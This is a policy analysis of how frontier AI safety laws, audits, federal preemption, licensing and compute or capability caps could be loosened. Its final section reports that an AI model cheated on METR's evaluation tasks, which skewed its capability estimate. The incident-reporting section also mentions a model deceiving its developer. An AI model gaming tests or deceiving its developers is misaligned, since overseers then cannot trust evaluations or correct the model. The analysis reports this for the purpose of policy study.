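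The definition of a developer leaves a second gap, similar to the nonbank bank loophole. A "frontier developer" is a person who trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of compute on it. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a subsidiary continues the training with 4 × 10^25. The finished model is above the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company used enough compute to be a frontier developer. The act includes affiliates' revenue when it measures a developer's revenue, but it does not mention affiliates when it measures compute.

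New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition, but it defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which would probably cover both companies. A California court might reach the same result, since SB 53 requires judges to interpret it liberally. The developer would reply that the legislature chose to count affiliates only for revenue. The Supreme Court accepted a similarly literal argument in *Dimension* in 1986.

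### Plans that developers write themselves

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on ten subjects, including how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and decides whether to release a model. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects. For example, a developer must define the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, but can set that level wherever it likes.

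The developer must then follow its own plan, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation if it does not. This gives the developer's lawyers a reason to promise less. The state can enforce a promise like "we will not release a model that scores above 40% on this test", but almost anything a company does will comply with "we will consider test results when we make release decisions". A developer can also weaken an existing plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders will know about the change but have no right to stop it.

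The frameworks that California and New York require cover nearly the same subjects, but California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks as identical despite this difference. New York also created an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, with power to make rules. The office could require real detail or accept a paragraph per subject.

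The act expressly lets New York's office consider further reporting and publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It doesn't give the office a similar power to remove duties, so the office's formal authority is mostly to tighten the rules. Developers pay the office's costs, which makes it somewhat harder for legislators to weaken the law by cutting the office's budget. Large developers must file a statement with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, on top of any unpaid fees. Over a year that is $365,000, or about 0.07% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

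Developers must report only serious incidents, and most of those listed involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A cyberattack by a model that cost its victims $200 million and injured nobody would probably not count, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is usually the first to judge whether that happened. Incident reports are confidential, as are the summaries that large developers must send the state about risks from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule", which the developer chooses in California and the office must agree to in New York. If an office accepted one summary a year instead of four, nobody outside it and the developer would know.

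### Federal rules and federal contracts

California and New York can each accept federal incident reporting in place of their own. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, rule or guidance document if its reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and it must withdraw the designation if they no longer are. New York's office has the same power and the same duty, and developers that use the federal route must still send it copies of their reports. This limits how far a friendly official can go, but "substantially" is an open word. New York requires a report within 72 hours. An official could decide that a federal deadline of five days was close enough. The power covers only incident reports, so neither state can use it to excuse developers from writing plans. (Whether Washington can displace the state laws altogether is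 a separate question.)

Under a less noticed exception, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the Defense Department bought a model on terms that barred the developer from disclosing anything about its risks, the developer could argue that it no longer had to publish its test results for that model. The word "strictly" should keep the exception small, and there are good reasons to keep some military information secret. But the exception would let a developer and a federal agency, neither of which answers to California's legislature, set the limits of a California law by contract.

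### Who could object?

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the California act. New York's attorney general can sue over the main duties, and the new office can impose the smaller fines for failing to file. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce that state's law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If an attorney general never sued, all the duties would remain in law, but developers would lose most of their reason to comply.

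Private suits could fill part of this gap only in California. As Wilson Sonsini points out, New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits under their acts, but California's SB 53 has no such clause and lets safety staff sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting dangers. A competitor that lost money might also sue under the state's general law against unlawful business practices, though the courts could decide the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general.

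State courts have their own rules on who can sue officials. California judges can let a citizen with no special injury sue to enforce a clear public duty, so someone could try to make the Office of Emergency Services withdraw its approval of a federal standard that had become too weak. New York courts usually require an injury different from the general public's. The 2024 decision that ended deference to agencies doesn't bind state judges interpreting state law. Illinois courts still give considerable weight to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so an agency there may have more room to reinterpret its law than a federal one.

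### Who audits the auditors?

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require audits of frontier developers. A large developer must hire an independent third party each year to check whether it meets the act's requirements for safety frameworks, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large. The developer must keep each report for the life of the model plus five years (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors must have appropriate experience and access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026).

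"Independent" and "appropriate" are open to interpretation, and the developer picks and pays the auditor. If an audit checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, even a careful auditor could pass a company that follows a very weak one. The field is also new. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, there is roughly a year and a half between the law's passage and the first audits to build the expertise those audits will need. If few qualified firms exist by then, officials may have to accept inexperienced ones, whose practices in 2028 could become the customary standard.

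California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither requires anyone to hire an auditor. The first, AB 1405, creates a public registry. From January 2029, only registered firms may audit the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work, and from taking on an audit if they have an interest that "would reasonably be expected" to impair their independence. An auditor's employees may not negotiate for a position with the company during the audit. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version lets them start the next day, so an auditor who hopes to work there has a reason to be lenient.

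California's Government Operations Agency may add stricter standards for auditors, but these apparently wouldn't bind accountants. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting all its independence requirements, including any the agency adds, if they follow their profession's own rules. One set of those rules comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a private association that could relax its code without a vote of the state legislature. Large accounting firms are likely to want much of this auditing work. Accountants do, however, have long experience with independence rules, which most AI testing firms lack.

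The second law, SB 813, covers "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognizes as experts in AI risk. An earlier version, analyzed by California State Assembly staff, would have created a standards commission. The final act gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, which has until January 2028 to write the criteria. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an organization manages its conflicts of interest and is free of control by the company it assesses. That company may pay market rates for its assessment, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also keep revising its criteria, with advice from working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

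Companies can ignore Senator Jerry McNerney's law, which his office calls a "voluntary flexible framework". But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a passed audit counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. Developers would therefore benefit from a recognized audit, and could get one most easily from the most lenient organization on the list. The agency can suspend or remove an organization for poor work, and whether it does so may matter more than the criteria.

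### The open terms together

The last column of the table shows who might sue over a looser reading or decision. Developers could challenge most of the stricter ones.

| Law | Open term or power | Who can change its effect | Direction | Who might challenge loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP | Commission, subject to a veto by Parliament or the Council | Either | Member states, Parliament, Council |
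| EU AI Act | Model that "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk | Commission, model by model | Looser | Member states, Parliament, Council; perhaps a competitor |
| EU AI Act | Designation of models below the threshold | Commission | Tighter | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act | Exceptions in Article 6(3) | Providers at first; Commission by guidelines or delegated act | Either, but a delegated act may not lower overall protection | Member states, Parliament, Council, if there is a delegated act |
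| EU AI Act | Who counts as a provider | Commission, by guidelines | Either | Almost nobody directly |
| EU AI Act | Code of practice | AI Office, the code's drafters, and developers through their frameworks | Either | Almost nobody directly |
| SB 53, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million | Legislature only | None without amendment | Not applicable |
| SB 53, RAISE Act | Content of safety plans | Developers; in New York also the new office | Either | State attorney general |
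| SB 53, RAISE Act | Federal incident reporting accepted instead | State offices | Slightly looser, through "substantially equivalent" | In California, perhaps any citizen |
| SB 53 | Conflicting federal contracts | Federal agencies and developers | Looser | State attorney general |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | "Independent" auditor with "appropriate" experience | Developers and auditors at first, then the attorney general | Either | State attorney general |
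| AB 1405 | Independence of auditors | State agency; professional bodies for accountants | Tighter by the agency, either way by the profession | Uncertain |
| SB 813 | Criteria for recognized verifiers | State agency | Either | Uncertain; developers need not use them |

### What had changed by December 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no clear case of an official loosening one of these laws without an amendment. The Commission's online text of Article 51 still gave the threshold as 10^25. California's first review of its definitions was due in January 2027, and New York's office had apparently issued no rules.

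This is weak evidence that the laws will last, because most of them have barely started. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on January 1, 2027, and California's rules for auditors take effect later.

Legislators have made the largest reductions so far, and have made them openly, through the Omnibus and New York's changes to its RAISE Act. The first version of the RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Before that version took effect, the legislature replaced it with one closer to California's law and cut both maximums by 90%. The governor signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies that can get legislators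 to make such changes have little need to ask an agency to reinterpret the law.

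## Can federal action override state AI laws that stay on the books?

Congress could preempt California's entire AI law, even though no official in the state can raise the law's compute threshold. Federal preemption has let banks avoid state limits on interest since 1978, although many of those limits still apply to other lenders.

### How banks carried their interest rates across state lines

In the 1970s, Minnesota's usury limit, the most interest a lender may charge, was 12% a year for credit cards, while Nebraska's was 18% on the first $1,000 of a balance. First National Bank of Omaha, a national bank based in Nebraska, offered its card to Minnesotans at Nebraska's rates. Marquette, a Minneapolis bank that had to obey the 12% limit, sued.

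The National Bank Act, which dates from the Civil War, lets a national bank charge any interest rate that is legal in the state where it is "located". In *Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha Service Corp.* (1978), the Supreme Court held unanimously that an Omaha bank was located in Nebraska, wherever its customers lived. The justices accepted that this might weaken state usury laws but said that only Congress could change the rule.

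The ruling let any one state weaken the interest rate caps of all the others by loosening its own. South Dakota removed its cap in 1980, and Citibank moved its credit card business there from New York. Delaware soon passed a similar law. In 1980, Congress also let state-chartered banks with federal deposit insurance charge out-of-state customers the rates their home state allowed, though states could opt out. In *Smiley v. Citibank* (1996), the Supreme Court deferred to the Comptroller's view that "interest" includes late fees, so banks could also charge out-of-state customers the late fees their home state allowed.

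Some states raised or repealed their interest rate caps to keep banks from leaving, but many caps remain. New York still limits most personal loans from unlicensed lenders to 16% a year and makes it a crime to charge more than 25%. But a Delaware bank can legally charge a New Yorker 29% on a credit card.

### The Comptroller's rules and their reversal

In the early 2000s, Georgia and several other states passed laws against predatory mortgages, which trap borrowers with high fees and penalties. In January 2004, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued rules that freed national banks from state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" their federal powers. The rules listed categories of such laws, including those on licensing, loan terms and disclosure.

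An earlier OCC rule had extended this protection to separate companies that banks owned. Michigan required mortgage lenders to register and let state officials inspect their books. Wachovia Mortgage complied until 2003, when it became a subsidiary of a national bank and gave up its registration. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that Michigan could not supervise the company. The majority relied on the National Bank Act itself and did not decide whether to defer to the OCC. The dissenters objected that Congress had never extended the banks' protection to state-chartered companies.

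The 2004 rules appear to have changed how banks lent. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) compared national banks in states that had predatory-lending laws with national banks in states that did not. After the OCC acted, national banks in the states with these laws made more loans with penalties for early repayment. Competing lenders also made more risky loans where national banks had a large share of the market. But many of the worst mortgages before 2008 came from lenders that the OCC did not regulate and that state officials could have stopped.

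Congress narrowed the OCC's power to override state laws in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Federal law now overrides a state consumer finance law only if the state law discriminates against national banks, "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers, or conflicts with another federal statute. The Comptroller has to make these decisions case by case, based on substantial evidence, and national banks' subsidiaries lost their protection from state law. Congress did not change the *Marquette* rule on interest rates.

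The OCC kept most of its 2004 list when it revised its rules in 2011, and some courts continued to favor banks. New York requires banks to pay at least 2% interest on money that mortgage borrowers set aside for taxes and insurance. A federal appeals court excused Bank of America from this requirement because the law tried to control a federal banking power, and the court held that the size of the burden didn't matter. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and told judges to assess how much a state law interferes with a bank in practice. It did not decide whether federal law preempts New York's law, and in December 2025 the OCC proposed to declare that law and similar ones preempted.

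### The executive order of December 2025

AI developers have no federal charter and no equivalent of the National Bank Act. President Trump still tried to get rid of state AI laws through an executive order on December 11, 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging such laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over from a $42.5 billion federal broadband program after states have paid for their networks.

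An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself. The Constitution ranks itself, treaties and federal "laws" above state law, and presidents do not make laws. They can only direct federal officials to use powers those officials already have. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), after President George W. Bush told state courts to follow an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and the justices held that the president could not make the ruling binding on states without Congress.

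The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or a federal statute. The order suggested arguing that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

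An agency can displace state law by rule, as the OCC did, if Congress has given it the power. The order called for the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state AI laws conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices. In July 2026 the commission sought comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

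EPIC has a strong argument, because a policy statement lacks the force of a rule and judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its statute. Even before deference ended, the Supreme Court gave no weight to an FDA declaration that drug labeling rules displaced state lawsuits, partly because the FDA had not first invited comments on it. The FTC has invited comments, but it still has to find a statute that conflicts with the state laws.

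The broadband condition has a similar weakness. Congress can attach conditions to its grants, but a president can enforce only those that Congress authorized. The 2021 act that created the broadband program does not mention state AI laws. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the condition.

By the end of November 2026, apparently no court had ruled on whether these theories defeat a state AI law. The best chance of a ruling came in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Before any decision, the legislature replaced the act with one based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Colorado had already postponed the act, and its governor had expressed doubts when he signed it.

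The White House also pressured state legislators directly. In February it wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it. An order that cannot preempt state laws can still discourage states from passing or keeping them if they fear expensive lawsuits or losing federal money.

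### From a moratorium to a narrower clause

Congress can preempt state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any regulation of AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a different bargain in their draft Great American AI Act. For three years, the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, federal law would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire auditors.

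The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes California's requirement to publish summaries of training data as "preempted", but the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". Roll Call points out that the draft itself doesn't make this distinction. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws.

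Federalizing the laws would have made them stricter in some respects. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft required audits every six months, where Illinois requires one a year, and allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal duties too. But the secretary of commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, could have updated key definitions by rule, including the replacement for one that only California's legislature can change.

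The three-year limit would have helped the states in one respect, because supporters of preemption would have had to win another vote in Congress to keep the federal duties and the ban on state laws from expiring. By contrast, the 1974 clause that preempted state health insurance rules had no expiry date. Critics still thought three years was too long. Fiefia calls it "a lifetime in AI" in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

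Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Read alone, the word "new" might exempt duties already in force in California, but not an amendment that strengthened them. States would keep their rules on child safety, government purchasing and companies that use AI, along with laws that apply generally.

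Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI policy, finds very little agreement among experts about what "generally applicable" means in preemption bills. If a state amended its product liability law to say that "products" include AI models, the law would still cover ladders and cars, but a developer could argue that the amendment singled out AI. In June, 203 state lawmakers warned that companies would use the broader clause in the first draft to challenge state laws in court.

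The FRONTIER Act would also limit other federal officials. Its emergency powers would let the secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes these powers as the "exclusive means" for any federal actor to do so. If the secretary declined to act, neither a state safety law nor another federal agency could easily restrict the model instead.

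### Federal floors and ceilings

On November 19, 2026, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption," in which a federal minimum displaces weaker state rules but lets states require more. A federal ceiling stops states from requiring more.

Suppose Congress requires developers to report serious incidents within seven days. New York requires a report within 72 hours, and Utah's failed bill would have allowed 15 days. If the federal law were a ceiling, states could not set a stricter deadline, and developers would have seven days everywhere. If it were a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, and the deadline in Utah would be seven days even if the state had passed its bill.

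Many rules are harder to compare than deadlines. A state might require an annual audit by a firm that does no other work for the developer, while federal law requires two audits a year by any licensed firm. Someone would have to decide which is more protective, and whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole. If Congress gave that decision to a federal agency, an official sympathetic to developers could gradually turn the federal minimum into a maximum by finding that stricter state laws were not "more protective".

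Trahan published a summary of her revision but not the text of the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, and would give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, says it leaves room for her state to set its own safeguards. The sponsors were still writing the bill's text.

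| Proposal | State rules displaced | Could states require more? |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, 2025 | Almost all regulation of AI, for ten years | No |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules on developing AI models, for three years | Not on development |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports | Not in those areas |
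| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Rules weaker than the federal ones | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | To be settled in the bill's text | Yes, according to its sponsors |

### One rulebook or several?

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argue for a single national law on the grounds that AI risks cross state lines. Most states have no frontier safety law, so a federal one would cover developers that those states cannot or will not regulate. The federal government also has classified intelligence and specialists that few states can match.

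Companies add that complying with many different laws is expensive. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, an estimate that depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

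These figures cover state AI laws of every kind, so they are a poor guide to the cost of frontier safety rules. Only three states have passed major frontier safety laws, and their requirements overlap heavily. Their main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, so overriding them would do almost nothing for small businesses. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, argues that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts as they ordinarily do.

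A ceiling also makes erosion more damaging, because one lenient federal reading of the law would apply in every state. That happened with mortgages after 2004, when the OCC displaced the state laws and borrowers had to rely on the OCC to protect them. The June draft let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, which would help if federal officials stopped bringing cases. But if the secretary of commerce narrowed the definitions, the states would have to use the narrower ones too.

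Some critics would still accept limited preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, opposed the June draft but would let Congress displace state rules on a specific function, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, if the federal system were strong enough. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law.

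### After the November elections

The midterm elections made a federal ceiling on state AI laws less likely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, and will control both chambers from January 2027. They also took full control of six more state governments, which may pass their own AI laws.

A strong floor would still need 60 votes in the Senate, as most bills do, so Democrats would need four Republicans. The president could then veto the bill, and in March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate but that an override would be hard at the current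 level of concern.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible floor vote on a combined package in December. By early December, Congress had enacted none of these bills. Deadlock leaves the state AI laws in force, whereas it helped banks because the National Bank Act already protected them and their critics had to pass a new law. Supporters of a ceiling could still try to attach one to a larger bill, as they did in 2025.

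## Would a licensing regime or a capability limit be harder to weaken?

Most of the AI laws passed so far let a developer release any model, as long as it publishes a safety plan and follows it. Some legislators and researchers want stronger restrictions. Under a licensing regime, a developer would need an authority's approval before it trained or released a model. A capability limit would ban models above a stated level of ability, or above a proxy for it such as training compute. Officials could weaken a license requirement one approval at a time. A capability limit would leave them less to decide, but someone would still have to measure whether a model exceeds it, and the result can depend on how they measure.

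### What the proposals would do

Licensing attracted wide attention in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) discusses requiring a license to deploy models that could endanger public safety, and potentially to develop them. It suggests using a very large amount of training compute to identify such models initially, but describes its definition as too imprecise for a law. In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models.

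The senators' 2025 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), was milder. It would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in a Department of Energy testing program and giving the department the model's code, weights and training data on request. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. But developers would not have to pass the tests, so a bad result would not stop a release. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements.

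The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines a capability limit with licensing. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* puts the threshold for an advanced system at 10^25 operations, which the department's secretary would adjust every year. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

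In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, outlines a law with audits, outside evaluators and "speed limits" on AI systems that build their successors. He proposes this instead of a pause, which he thinks is neither feasible nor desirable. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the government could block unsafe models under his plan, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one.

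As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had enacted a general license requirement or a capability limit for frontier models. The Sanders-Casar bill was still in committee, and Sanders planned to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. An order he signed in June created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before releasing them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

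### How approvals get easier

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares AI licensing to the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. In each case, the company has to show that its product is safe before using or selling it. A regulator can refuse a weak application without proving in court that the product would hurt someone.

US law usually requires clinical trials for a new drug but is more lenient with many medical devices. Since 1976, a company has been able to sell such a device after showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, often without a clinical trial. The new device can then serve as the comparison for the next one, so small differences may add up until the latest device differs greatly from the first. The FDA cleared a metal hip implant made by DePuy this way, and the company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed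 a second operation.

AI developers would have good reason to ask for a similar shortcut. They revise their models every few months, and a full review of each revision could take longer than the revision stays in use. After ten short reviews, a developer could be selling a much more capable model that nobody had fully tested.

The waiting period in Amodei's outline has a similar weakness. Officials can easily count 60 days, but they first have to decide whether a model is new. A developer that updates its model every week could describe each version as an improvement on the old one, so the waiting period might never begin.

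Licensing does create records that a later administration or a congressional committee can examine, because each approval should leave an application, test results and a decision. The House committee that published chip export licenses in November could do so only because companies had needed them. Officials can also revoke a license. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, companies could lose their authorization to operate, and the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

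Cutting an agency's budget is a common way to weaken a restriction, but it would not help developers during the pause in that bill. The Standard reports that the pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules, so developers would need Congress to fund the department. A sympathetic secretary could then end the pause by issuing rules that approved almost everything.

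### A cap of 10^26 operations

A fixed cap involves no approvals. If Congress banned all training runs above 10^26 operations, the secretary could not let one company use 2 × 10^26 because its model seemed harmless. But the cap would permit more capable models each year, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute.

If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a model trained with 10^26 operations performs like one that would originally have needed *g*^*t* × 10^26. If efficiency triples each year, then two years after Congress passes the law, a cap of 10^26 operations would allow models as capable as those that needed 9 × 10^26 operations when it passed.

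Estimates of *g* vary widely. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of about 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025, Amodei guessed the factor was around 4. The Epoch estimate used models released up to 2023, so the current rate could be quite different. The table assumes each rate stays constant, which makes the five-year column much more speculative.

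| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^26 operations would be worth after two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.2 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^28 |
| 4 times | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^29 |
| 5.3 times | 2.8 × 10^27 | 4.2 × 10^29 |

The cap would still slow developers down. Without it, developers who quadrupled their training compute and tripled its efficiency every year would multiply their effective compute by 12 a year. Once they reached the cap, their effective compute would only triple each year, through efficiency gains alone.

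Keeping the permitted level of ability constant at that rate would require lowering the cap to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. The bills differ on who could change their thresholds. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, lets the energy secretary propose a new definition to replace 10^26, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. That is about as hard as passing a new law, so it would stop a secretary from weakening the threshold but also from keeping it up to date. The Sanders-Casar bill sets what The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* calls "an adaptable and rolling threshold" and gives its secretary exclusive authority over the criteria. A secretary could use that power to keep up with better algorithms or to exempt all but a few models.

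The agency would also have to decide which operations count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list several questions a law would need to answer. It is unclear whether the total should include the compute developers use to generate training data with AI models. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so some of the work happens twice. If models eventually keep learning after release, the line between training a model and using it may disappear.

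These questions can determine whether a model is legal. A developer might use 9 × 10^25 operations for its main training run and another 3 × 10^25 to generate the training data. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 would be over the cap, but the developer would comply if the agency issued guidance that didn't count data generation.

A training cap also does not limit the compute a model uses to answer questions. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better on many tasks when it had more time to work on them. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although it probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working together are necessarily safer than one large one.

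Legislators could instead limit the supply of computing power. Another Sanders bill, from March, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers (U.S. Congress, 2026). Inspectors can see a building more easily than they can count computing operations, but companies could still put faster chips into the data centers they already have.

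### A 40-hour limit on tasks

A capability limit would avoid the problem of better algorithms, because it applies however a developer built the model. For example, Congress could ban any model that can complete tasks that take a skilled person more than 40 hours.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, already makes this kind of measurement. It gives a model tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR considered none of these figures robust.

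Under the invented law, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal by the first figure and illegal by the other two. The estimate is lower when cheated attempts count as failures and higher when they count as successes. An official could defend counting them as failures because the model did not do the task it was given, or as successes because cheating may itself take considerable skill.

The agency could also change the result by requiring a higher rate of success. A model that completes 50-hour tasks half the time might reach a success rate of four in five only on 10-hour tasks. Judges would interpret the words "can complete" for themselves but would probably defer to the agency on the details of scoring. Congress could write a scoring method into the act, but developers would then know exactly which test to prepare for, and the test would become outdated.

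A developer also has some control over the evidence of what its model can do. Testers find more abilities when they spend more time and give a model better tools, so a developer that wants a low score can test less thoroughly. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties would discourage developers from looking for them. They add that such properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, so a developer might learn that a model is illegal only after building it.

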